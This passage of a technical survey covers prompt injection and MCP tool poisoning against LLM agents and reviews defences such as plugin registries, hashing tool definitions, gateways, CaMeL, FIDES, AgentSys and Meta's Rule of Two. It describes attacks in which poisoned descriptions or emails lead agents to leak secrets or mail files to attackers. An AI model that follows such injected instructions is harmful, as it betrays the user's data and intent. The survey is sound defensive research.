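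*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026) tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using eleven agent frameworks and OpenAI's plain API. Each agent had an honest plugin, a malicious plugin and a folder containing a secret. Under a broad definition of success, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but only 12% of those delivered the secret to the attacker's web server. In about half of the successful attacks, the agent passed the attacker's address to one of the malicious plugin's tools, which recorded the call and sent nothing.

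The choice of model mattered most. Attacks succeeded in 0.4% of cases with Claude Fable 5 and 49.7% with Amazon's Nova Pro. The scenarios came from published attacks, so some models may have been trained on similar ones. None of the frameworks checked the content of descriptions. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported this, LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass on a plugin's text unchanged, and Microsoft that its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted. Any checking is therefore up to the application's developer.

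### Registries and signatures

An operator can keep a registry of approved plugins and have the application refuse all others. This guarantees that someone has approved each plugin the application uses, but not that they examined it closely.

ClawHub, the marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw, let people publish skills with almost no checks, and many of those skills were malicious. Skills are packages of written instructions, often with code, that extend what an agent can do. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), anyone with an account more than a week old could publish one. By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. The skills stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. An early audit cited in *ASTELD* (2026) found that 341 of 2,857 skills, or 12%, were malicious.

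The attackers also inflated download counts and ratings, so popularity was not a reliable sign of safety. It is a weak sign for MCP plugins too. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found no correlation between a plugin's GitHub stars and the number of security problems a scanner reported in its code.

A registry can also verify who its publishers are and require them to sign their packages with a private key. A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed this exact package, but the package's text may still be harmful, since a publisher can sign a poisoned description and a thief can sign with a stolen key. Verified identities still make it harder for a banned publisher to return under a new name, and they let an operator remove everything that publisher has signed.

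Approving a plugin's registry entry may not include reviewing the text the model will read. Kraishan found no tool definitions in the 72,606 version records that the official MCP registry held in August 2026. The application gets those definitions from the plugin itself. Yet the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported in March that most applications trust a plugin once it is installed and make no further distinctions. This is risky if the application also skips user approval because of the plugin's own labels, such as one marking a tool as read-only. The specification requires applications to treat such labels as untrusted unless the plugin's server is trusted.

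### Reviewing descriptions and storing a hash

A reviewer needs to see the complete tool definition, including the parameter descriptions and any invisible characters. The review guarantees only that a person has seen this version of the text. The reviewer should notice obvious instructions about other tools or about hiding something from the user, but may miss a false statement about how mail works.

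Automatic scanning catches some of the rest. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of the nine only recommended a related tool, which is normal in a description. The scanner missed attacks in other languages and attacks worded as policy statements, and it couldn't catch instructions that arrived in a tool's results.

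In *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools*, Alfred and Bob (2026) report much better results for their company's scanner, which caught all 20 planted attacks and flagged none of 42 real tools. But the company planted those attacks itself, which makes them a much easier test than attacks by someone trying to evade the scanner.

Once a reviewer has approved a definition, the application can store a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text changes:

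```python
def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

def approved_tools(plugin_id, tools, approvals):
    return [t for t in tools
            if approvals.get((plugin_id, t["name"])) == fingerprint(t)]
```

Each time the application receives a list of tools, it runs `approved_tools` and gives the model only the tools that function returns. The model doesn't receive a new or altered tool until someone approves it. The hash covers the whole tool definition because instructions in a parameter's description also reach the model.

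This guarantees that the model reads the definition the reviewer approved. If the definition was already poisoned when the reviewer approved it, the application stores the poisoned version as good, as Alfred and Bob acknowledge. The hash also doesn't cover the plugin's code or its results. For a plugin that runs on the user's machine, the application can also fix the package version and store a hash of the package. A hosted plugin's publisher can change its code without anyone outside noticing.

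Legitimate changes are common enough to make repeated approval a burden. Kraishan compared the versions of 8,900 plugins and found that 40.6% had changed their registry description or another advertised detail while keeping the same identifiers. More worryingly, 370 plugins (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a routine move and a takeover look the same in the registry. The application should therefore store the host as well and ask for approval again if it changes. Showing the reviewer only what changed in the text makes each approval quicker.

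An operator also has to decide which plugins to recheck. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that rechecking plugins based on how often they had changed before missed too many changes. It recommends tying approval to the exact content and checking every plugin at regular intervals.

### Namespaces and isolation

Two plugins, one of them malicious, may both offer a tool called `send_email`. If the application keeps only one definition, the model may call the malicious version. The specification advises adding a prefix to tool names for each plugin, but warns against using the name the plugin gives itself, because another plugin can claim the same one. The application should assign its own prefix, such as `mail1` in `mail1.send_email`.

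Separate namespaces guarantee that a full tool name refers to one plugin. They don't stop the model from choosing a malicious tool whose description sounds more relevant, and they wouldn't have stopped Invariant Labs' second experiment, in which the agent called the correct email tool. One framework, Pydantic AI, is stricter and refuses to load a plugin with a duplicate name, which blocked the 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name. Attacks against it succeeded 16.6% of the time overall, compared with 23% to 26% for nine of the other configurations.

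Developers can also run each plugin in its own container with its own credentials, which keeps it from reading other plugins' files and keys directly. But the plugin's description still reaches the same model, and instructions in it can lead the model to fetch that data for the plugin through other tools.

An application can deal with that problem by keeping plugins in separate model inputs. If the mail assistant never receives the adding tool's description, the description can't affect how it sends mail. The application can connect only the plugins a task needs, or have a separate model use the risky plugin and return a single number. Separation is harder when a task needs free text from one plugin in order to act through another, because the model that acts has to read that text.

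Even tools from a single benign plugin can be unsafe together. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plugin with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The first blocks dangerous commands but doesn't check the contents of a script that the second has written. A reviewer who examines each tool separately would miss this.

### Gateways and returned text

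A gateway is a program that sits between the application and all its plugins. It can refuse unapproved plugins, compare hashes, apply the rules on tool calls and pass results through a detector. It can also log every call, which the MCP specification recommends but doesn't require. The log should include the full arguments, since they were the only place the wrong address appeared in Invariant Labs' experiment.

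A gateway's guarantees cover only traffic that passes through it. A plugin that runs on the user's machine may communicate with the application directly, so the operator has to block that route or have the gateway start the plugin. The gateway is also a valuable target because it handles every message and credential the plugins use. Its logs need the same protection as the mailbox.

Tool results are untrusted content, even when they come from a trusted publisher's plugin, because vetting the plugin doesn't vet the text it returns. *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents* (Manic, 2026) describes websites that offer tools to visiting agents. An honest site's tool may return user comments, and one of those comments may contain an injection.

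If a plugin uses MCP to declare the structure of its results, the gateway can reject any result that doesn't match, as well as searching for suspicious text. This is strong protection for a tool that returns a single number, but it does little for mail or comments.

### How many public plugins have flaws

Surveys from 2026 disagree about how common poisoned plugins are. Kraishan scanned source code from the official registry. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested live plugins on the internet. Zha and colleagues analysed code from several marketplaces and GitHub.

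| Survey | Plugins examined | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | 14,353 | No openly poisoned descriptions; an estimated 7.6% with a serious flaw of another kind |
| Padilla | 414 | 47 flagged for tool poisoning and 22 for injection through results; 68 flaws of all kinds confirmed by hand |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 | 27,123 suspected flaws, 31% of them involving a combination of tools |

Kraishan's result of zero covers only poisoning that matches known patterns, so it could miss the subtle wording that also gets past description scanners. Padilla's 47 is probably too high as a count of malicious plugins. One of the tests behind it sends a false tool definition to a plugin and checks whether the definition comes back in a response, which can happen with a plugin that is badly written but not malicious. Padilla hasn't measured how often these tests raise false alarms.

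Zha and colleagues' total is the number of reported flaws, not all of which are confirmed. They checked 150 of the reports by hand and confirmed 124. Registry counts also include many plugins that don't work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tested 400 plugins drawn at random, and only 48.8% completed the first exchange with an application.

Ordinary security faults were far more common than openly poisoned descriptions. Of the 414 plugins Padilla studied, 91.8% had no OAuth, although some of those used another form of authentication. Low rates of poisoning are not safe to rely on, because a few accounts filled the ClawHub marketplace with malicious skills within weeks.

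### Messages from other agents

Some applications divide a task among several agents. For example, one agent might read documents while another runs calculations, and an orchestrator assigns the work and combines the answers. Each agent receives the others' messages as text, so an injection in a document can reach an agent that never opened it. A message therefore deserves no more trust than the least trusted text its sender has read.

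In September 2026, Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested 14 routes for injection in a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They wrote 50 injections for each route, tried them on three models and reported the highest success rate. An attack succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted role. They then added four defences:

- **Signing:** Each message carries a signature and a record of the agents that contributed to it. The receiving agent sets unsigned messages aside.
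- **Sanitizing:** The application checks the structure and length of every message and runs a classifier that looks for instructions.
- **Limited tools:** Each agent's access token covers only the tools for its role.
- **Anomaly detection:** A monitor compares the flow of messages with the expected workflow.

The table gives attack success rates with the agents' original prompts alone, with each defence added separately, and with all four together.

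| Where the injection enters | Prompts only | Signing | Sanitizing | Limited tools | Anomaly detection | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's input (3 routes) | 19% | 19% | 8.4% | 19% | 14% | 3.8% |
| Tool results and descriptions (4) | 43% | 43% | 9.5% | 34% | 38% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents (4) | 31% | 2.8% | 31% | 31% | 24% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination (3) | 28% | 18% | 22% | 16% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

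Averaged over the 14 routes, sanitizing alone reduces attack success from 31.2% to about 18%, signing to 21%, anomaly detection to 22% and limiting tools to 26%. Paul and Nandy report 4.2% with all four defences, although the rates in the last column average 3.2%. Limiting tools lowers the average least, but it stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role.

The result for signing needs some caution because an agent that has followed an injection can put a valid signature on its own harmful message. A signature only stops an attacker from forging one. One of the routes that signing is supposed to block is a compromised agent putting instructions in its output, but Paul and Nandy don't explain how a signature would stop this. The record of contributors might help if the receiving agent's application used it to restrict what the message can trigger.

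The defences added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds, and the classifier flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. These figures come from a single system running older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). The set of injections was also fixed, so the 4.2% is a poor guide to how an attacker who keeps trying would fare. In a much smaller test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a single prompt failed to extract a secret from a group of cooperating agents in all five trials. When the attacker could repeat it up to 15 times, it succeeded in three of five.

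## Keeping untrusted data from steering tool calls

Rules on tool calls check a recipient's address but not its source, so they may accept an address that an attacker added to the user's meeting notes.

Several designs record where each value came from, and most of them also keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. They are designed on the assumption that an injection will succeed against any model that reads it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. An injection may still make a model write nonsense, but it can't make that model call a tool, such as one that sends a file.

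### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes work between them and stores untrusted text in named variables. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, this happens:

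1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email, to be stored as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and confirms only that `$VAR1` now exists.
4. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller sends the text of the email to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
6. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

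If untrusted text manipulates the quarantined model, the value in `$VAR2` will be bad, but the privileged model still sees only variable names. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the reply is on the list and pass it to the privileged model, since a word like "invoice" can't carry an instruction.

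Willison himself called the proposal "pretty bad". It makes an application much harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits Google DeepMind researchers with finding a gap in the design. For example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to extract the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The controller then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

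### Fixed plans and typed answers

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including Willison's. Each gives up some of an agent's flexibility in exchange for protection.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from predefined actions and never sees their results | In the user's request, pick a different action from the list |
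| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content those calls handle |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted value, which code or another model combines with the rest | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads untrusted text into variables | Change what a variable contains |
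| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The application drops the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its reply | Affect the first step, such as a database query |

In plan-then-execute, the application stores the list of calls and refuses any call not on it. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to a boss named John Doe, the plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send John the message. The application fixes the calls and the recipient before it opens the calendar, so an attacker's calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can completely rewrite the body of the message.

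The map-reduce pattern limits what a model that reads untrusted data can pass on. Suppose the user wants this month's invoices forwarded to the accounting department. The application starts one isolated model per file, and each answers only "yes" or "no" to whether its file contains an invoice. Ordinary code collects the files with a "yes", and another model writes the email. A malicious file can cause a false "yes" and be forwarded to accounting, but its author could have achieved the same by sending a real invoice. The file can't affect the answer for any other file.

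The answer's type must leave no room for an instruction, as with the fields of a web form. Red Hat calls this approach type-directed privilege separation and notes its drawbacks. Developers have to design it separately for each application, and the agent that acts sometimes fails because the conversion removed context it needed. An injection can also still make the agent that reads the untrusted data waste time and tokens.

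### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, closes the gap in Willison's pattern by recording where each value came from. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model without tools extracts the information the program needs from untrusted text. A custom interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before every tool call.

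Suppose the mail assistant's user writes: "Send Anna (anna@example.com) a summary of today's messages, and send our price list to the new client, whose address is in one of them." The privileged model sees only this request and might write:

```python
mail = read_mail(day="today")
summary = ask_reader("Summarize these messages.", mail, returns=str)
client = ask_reader("Find the new client's address.", mail,
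                    returns=EmailAddress)
send_mail(to="anna@example.com", body=summary)
prices = find_file("price list")
send_mail(to=client, body="Our current prices.", attachment=prices)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. The user's policy allows all reading. It allows outgoing mail if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, and otherwise the application has to ask the user.

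| Step | Value | Where it came from | Policy check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mail | `mail` | Everyone who wrote today, including the stranger: untrusted | Allowed |
| Summarize | `summary` | Derived from `mail`: untrusted | No outside effect |
| Find the address | `client` | Derived from `mail`: untrusted | No outside effect |
| Write to Anna | Anna's address | The user's request: trusted | Allowed, because only the recipient has to be trusted |
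| Find the file | `prices` | The user's own files: trusted | Allowed |
| Write to the client | `client` | Derived from `mail`: untrusted | Held until the user approves the address |

The stranger's paragraph contains a request for a confidential file. The program has no line that looks for that file, and the privileged model won't add one because it never reads the paragraph. The paragraph can still cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address as the client's. But the interpreter keeps the tag on that value, so the application shows the address to the user before sending the price list, whereas Willison's original design would have sent it without this check.

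*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first of these protections control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can decide which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a branch. The policies cover the data that moves through an otherwise valid plan. For example, a policy can forbid emailing anything derived from a private file to someone who isn't allowed to read that file.

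Splitting the work between two models can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The provider of the privileged model then never receives the mail.

### What CaMeL achieves and costs

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, list CaMeL's published AgentDojo results with GPT-4o next to their own tests of other defences:

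| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% | 50.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 74.1% | 69.2% |

The sanitizer, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence, is a language model that removes suspicious text from each tool result. It also stopped every attack and prevented fewer tasks from being completed, but it isn't guaranteed to catch the next attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. Both a defence with a structural guarantee and a filter that happens to catch these particular attacks can achieve an attack success rate of 0%, so the case for CaMeL rests more on its design than on this score.

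In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) separated the effect of the fixed program from that of the policies by rerunning CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policy checks on and off.

| Model | Tasks completed, checks off | Tasks completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

Five of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off, and none succeeded with them on in the runs that finished. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the fixed program. The policies stopped the last few attacks but also kept almost half the tasks from being completed. The fixed program was effective partly because, in two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file access that the user's task doesn't involve. With only 16 tasks, the completion rates are uncertain by more than 20 percentage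 points either way.

Two of the five successes were in pairs where the fixed program should have been enough. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program that read each instruction and ran the matching tool, so whoever wrote the file could again control the tool calls.

CaMeL also needs more computation. *Kairos* (2026) reports that it uses about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens of an ordinary agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested an agent that operates a desktop computer. On 17 tasks, output rose from 13,120 tokens to 456,105, and input from 1.8 million to 3.0 million. The defended agent had five attempts at each task, which may account for part of the difference.

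The effort of writing policies is harder to measure. For every tool, someone has to decide which sources may supply each argument and who may receive which data, and keep those decisions current. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits that he has trouble with such policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their own CaMeL agents without any, partly because their choice among the many possible policies would have been arbitrary. Users have to approve or reject whatever the policies don't settle.

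### Information-flow labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the usual loop in which a model chooses one tool call after another. FIDES gives every piece of data a label with two parts. The integrity part marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the confidentiality part lists the people who may read it.

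A value computed from other values takes the most restrictive combination of their labels. For two inputs with integrity *i*₁ and *i*₂ and reader sets *R*₁ and *R*₂, the rule is

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

T ⊔ T is T, and every other combination is U. The intersection *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ contains only the people who may read both inputs. A model's output counts as computed from its entire input, because nobody can tell exactly which parts influenced the output.

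The application then makes up to two checks before a tool call:

- **Integrity:** a consequential call may run only if the decision to make it, and every argument that matters, has the label T.
- **Confidentiality:** data with reader set *R* may go to a set of recipients *S* only if *S* ⊆ *R*, so that every recipient is already a permitted reader.

Suppose the confidential contract has the label (T, {user, Anna}) and the stranger's email has (U, {user, stranger}). A model reads both and asks to mail the contract to the stranger. Everything it writes now has the label

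(T, {user, Anna}) ⊔ (U, {user, stranger}) = (U, {user})

The integrity check fails because the email may have influenced the decision. The confidentiality check fails because the stranger isn't in {user}. The application therefore refuses the call without examining the email's text.

In an ordinary agent, this rule soon blocks useful work, because after one untrusted email all of the model's later decisions are labeled U. FIDES therefore puts the untrusted parts of a tool result into variables and shows the model only the trusted parts. The model can pass a variable to a tool or have an isolated model answer a question about its contents. For example, to send Anna a summary of some emails, the main model has the isolated model write the summary, then passes the variable that holds it to the mail tool. The decision to send the email and Anna's address are still labeled T. Only the body is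 labeled U, and a policy for the mail tool can allow an untrusted body.

The confidentiality check would still refuse this message because Anna isn't a permitted reader of the stranger's email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which extends FIDES, requires tools that send data to pass only one of the two checks. If no untrusted text influenced the decision, it treats the disclosure as intended by the user. The summary can then go to Anna, but the contract for the stranger is still blocked because it fails both checks.

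Sometimes the model needs a variable's contents to decide what to do. It can read the variable, which lowers its integrity to untrusted (U) from then on. It can also send the isolated model a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. FIDES can record the type of an answer in its label, so a policy can allow a Boolean where it would block free text.

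Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES has an average completion rate of about 50%, close to CaMeL's published 53.6%. Hiding text in variables helped everywhere except travel, where many tools are allowed to run even after the agent has read untrusted text and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, completion in travel rose from 41% to 68%.

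Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent without checks, 21 against FIDES with its checks switched off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. AgentDojo's code recorded three successes with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues examined and discounted them.

Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack in the benchmark could come through a field labeled trusted. In a real deployment, a developer labeling data such as a mailbox has to guess which fields an attacker can write to. Costa and colleagues also note that questioning the isolated model adds turns, which increases delay and token use, but they didn't measure the increase.

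### Labels as a way to ask the user less

The drop in completed tasks looks smaller once approvals enter the comparison. Many products with ordinary agents ask the user before every consequential call, whereas an agent with labels has to ask only when a check fails. Kolluri and colleagues counted these requests on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed in completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
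|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES by showing the model the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that complies with them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. If an email lists ten things to do, endorsing the email once replaces ten approvals of individual tool calls. The risk is that the user endorses the email without noticing an injection in it, and the agent then treats all of its text as trusted.

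Shell commands are a harder case because the text of a command doesn't reliably show which files it will read or change. Users are also poor judges of these commands. Anthropic reports that users approve about 93% of the permission requests in Claude Code, its coding agent.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) bases a command's labels on what the command actually does. It runs the command in a sandbox, observes which files and servers the command reads, and combines their labels as the command runs. It checks each network request before forwarding it. It keeps file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then accepts or discards them together, according to the policy or the user's decision. It stores the labels with the files, so they still apply in later sessions.

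The evaluation compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that requires approval for every action it can't guarantee is safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but the agent completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks. In a separate test without approvals, none of 19 attacks succeeded, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

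### Isolated workers in AgentSys

Wen and colleagues introduced AgentSys in February 2026. It drops the fixed program so that the agent can adapt. The main agent starts a separate worker for each tool call. The worker reads the raw result and returns only values that fit a declared structure, which ordinary code parses. The text of the email and the worker's reasoning never enter the main agent's history. Workers can start their own workers for subtasks, and a validator checks these nested tool calls when they could change something.

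On AgentDojo, AgentSys's isolation alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.19%. With the validator and a text-cleaning step added, the rate was 0.78% on AgentDojo and 4.25% on the ASB benchmark. Agents completed 64.36% of AgentDojo tasks with AgentSys and 63.54% without a defence, so it avoids the drop in task completion seen with CaMeL and FIDES. Its guarantees are weaker than theirs, however, because the main agent reads the returned values before choosing its next call, and a value that may contain free text can also contain an instruction.

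### What these designs guarantee

CaMeL guarantees that text returned by a tool can't add a tool call to the program, and that every call satisfies the policy. FIDES guarantees only the second, since its model chooses calls as it goes. Both guarantees hold however persuasive an injection is, because neither relies on a model to resist it. They assume that the user's request contains no injection, the labels are correct and the code that tracks them has no errors.

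*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to show what security agents with a fixed plan can guarantee. It compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same rules, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it about the user's data that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. Suppose an assistant sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains only the calendar doesn't make the assistant insecure, because a genuine meeting request would have obtained it too. If the injection also obtains a password reset code, the assistant is insecure, because the reference agent would never send one.

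The main theorem is that an agent is secure in this sense if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, the application has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. The proof covers injections that each cause a single tool call, and attackers who see the content and order of messages but not their timing. Withdrawing the tools later is unsafe even if the agent hasn't yet opened a confidential file, because it may remember private data from an earlier session.

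Dongol also examined approvals. If the user approves one use of the mail tool, an injected call can use that approval to send private data. Approving the exact message prevents this, though someone who can observe when messages arrive might still learn whether a piece of private data equals the approved text. The theorem doesn't show that an application is useful, since one that refuses every call is also secure by this definition.

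None of these designs keeps false content out of a summary. An injection can make the isolated model leave out a message or falsely report that a supplier has changed its bank account. The application then delivers the summary as planned, and the reader may act on it.

The summary becomes more dangerous if it goes to another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantees don't hold when one CaMeL agent calls another. The second agent treats the message as its user's request, although the message may contain text the first agent had marked as untrusted. Their remedy is to send instructions and data through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with separate channels.

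An attacker may also supply a wrong value where the policy permits an untrusted one. If the user asks the assistant to add a meeting from an email to the calendar, the time has to come from the email. In Garby and colleagues' tests of their own agent, which also uses labels, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on the same pair of tasks. The user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Labels can show that the amount and the account came from the file, but not whether the payment request is genuine. The CaMeL researchers had encountered the same case and placed it outside what their system is meant to stop.

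The guarantee fails if the policies or labels are wrong. A policy that marks all mail from colleagues as trusted also covers a stranger's text that a colleague has forwarded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes CaMeL for treating the whole initial prompt as trusted, which is a problem when the user has pasted outside text into it.

The tracking can fail. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program inserted it into a longer string. It also did not track some of the information a program can reveal by skipping a step or restarting after an error. FIDES intentionally does not track such indirect leaks, because doing so would block too many legitimate calls. Garby and colleagues' own interpreter has machine-checked proofs that its tracking is sound, although a program can still deliberately mark untrusted data as trusted.

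Finally, CaMeL's privileged model can't plan a task such as "do what Alice's email asks" in advance, because the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues found that this is true of 5% of workspace tasks, 10% of travel tasks, 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks in AgentDojo. A developer can sometimes reduce the decision about which calls to make to a choice from a fixed list. Otherwise the user has to approve the calls or the application has to refuse the task.

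### Rules against combining three capabilities

Many developers won't build an interpreter or label every field. A simpler approach is to consider only what an agent can do. In June 2025, Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find private data and send it out.

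Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for each session, meaning the period in which an agent keeps the same context. Without supervision, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that could delete files without leaking them.

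The mail assistant has all three properties, and Meta's example is a similar agent. The developer can remove any one property by having the agent read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without the user's real inbox, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The last option is usually the most practical for an office assistant, and ordinary code can enforce it.

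An agent with only two of the properties can still do some harm. A browsing agent without access to private data can post or submit a form at an attacker's direction, and an agent that can't send anything can still mislead its user. Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences. Red Hat adds that the rule depends on correct labels for data and tools, and that attackers find ways to manipulate sources that were once trustworthy.

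The rule also excludes some of the most useful assistants. An agent that sorts and answers mail overnight needs all three properties, but nobody is awake to supervise it. Meta concedes that the rule fits such background work badly. The rule is also coarser than labels. Once a session contains a stranger's email and a private file, the rule treats a reply to Anna the same as a reply to the stranger.

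Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, it can browse the web with no access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate when it opens internal systems. Dongol's result on late withdrawal adds the condition that the agent must not hold anything private while it is browsing, including the user's request and whatever it remembers from earlier sessions.

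## How well the defences hold against persistent attackers

An attacker trying to steal a file from a user's mailbox can send another email if the first one fails. Fixed attack sets don't test for this, so a defence can look much stronger against them than it is. MELON stopped nearly all fixed attacks, but He and colleagues' automated attacker, which kept revising its texts, defeated it in most cases.

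### Fixed and adaptive tests

Fixed attacks are easy to rerun after every change, and everyone can use the same ones. But developers can also read them and use them to choose thresholds and train models. A real attacker would rewrite an attack that failed, while the attacks in a fixed set stay the same. Attack sets also become less useful as models improve. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on tests before the model's release, Anthropic explains that it dropped a benchmark called ART because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

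In an adaptive test, the attacker learns whether each text worked and revises it, up to a fixed number of attempts. The evaluator counts both the successful attempts and the tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and the attackers broke most of them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that some models have harmful prompts that no filter using much less compute than the model can reliably recognize.

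Anthropic describes its own adaptive tests as deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its application, and repeated attempts make them easier to notice. These constraints are weaker for a product anyone can buy than for a company's private system. An attacker can subscribe to the same mail assistant, practise on their own inbox, and send the victim only the text that worked, so the victim's operator sees a single attempt.

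### What repeated attempts add

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, runs public contests in which people write injections against leading models. It keeps the attacks that worked across several models and uses them to test newer ones. The tasks involve programming, calling tools and operating a computer through its screen. The attacker's goals include stealing data, destroying it and moving money.

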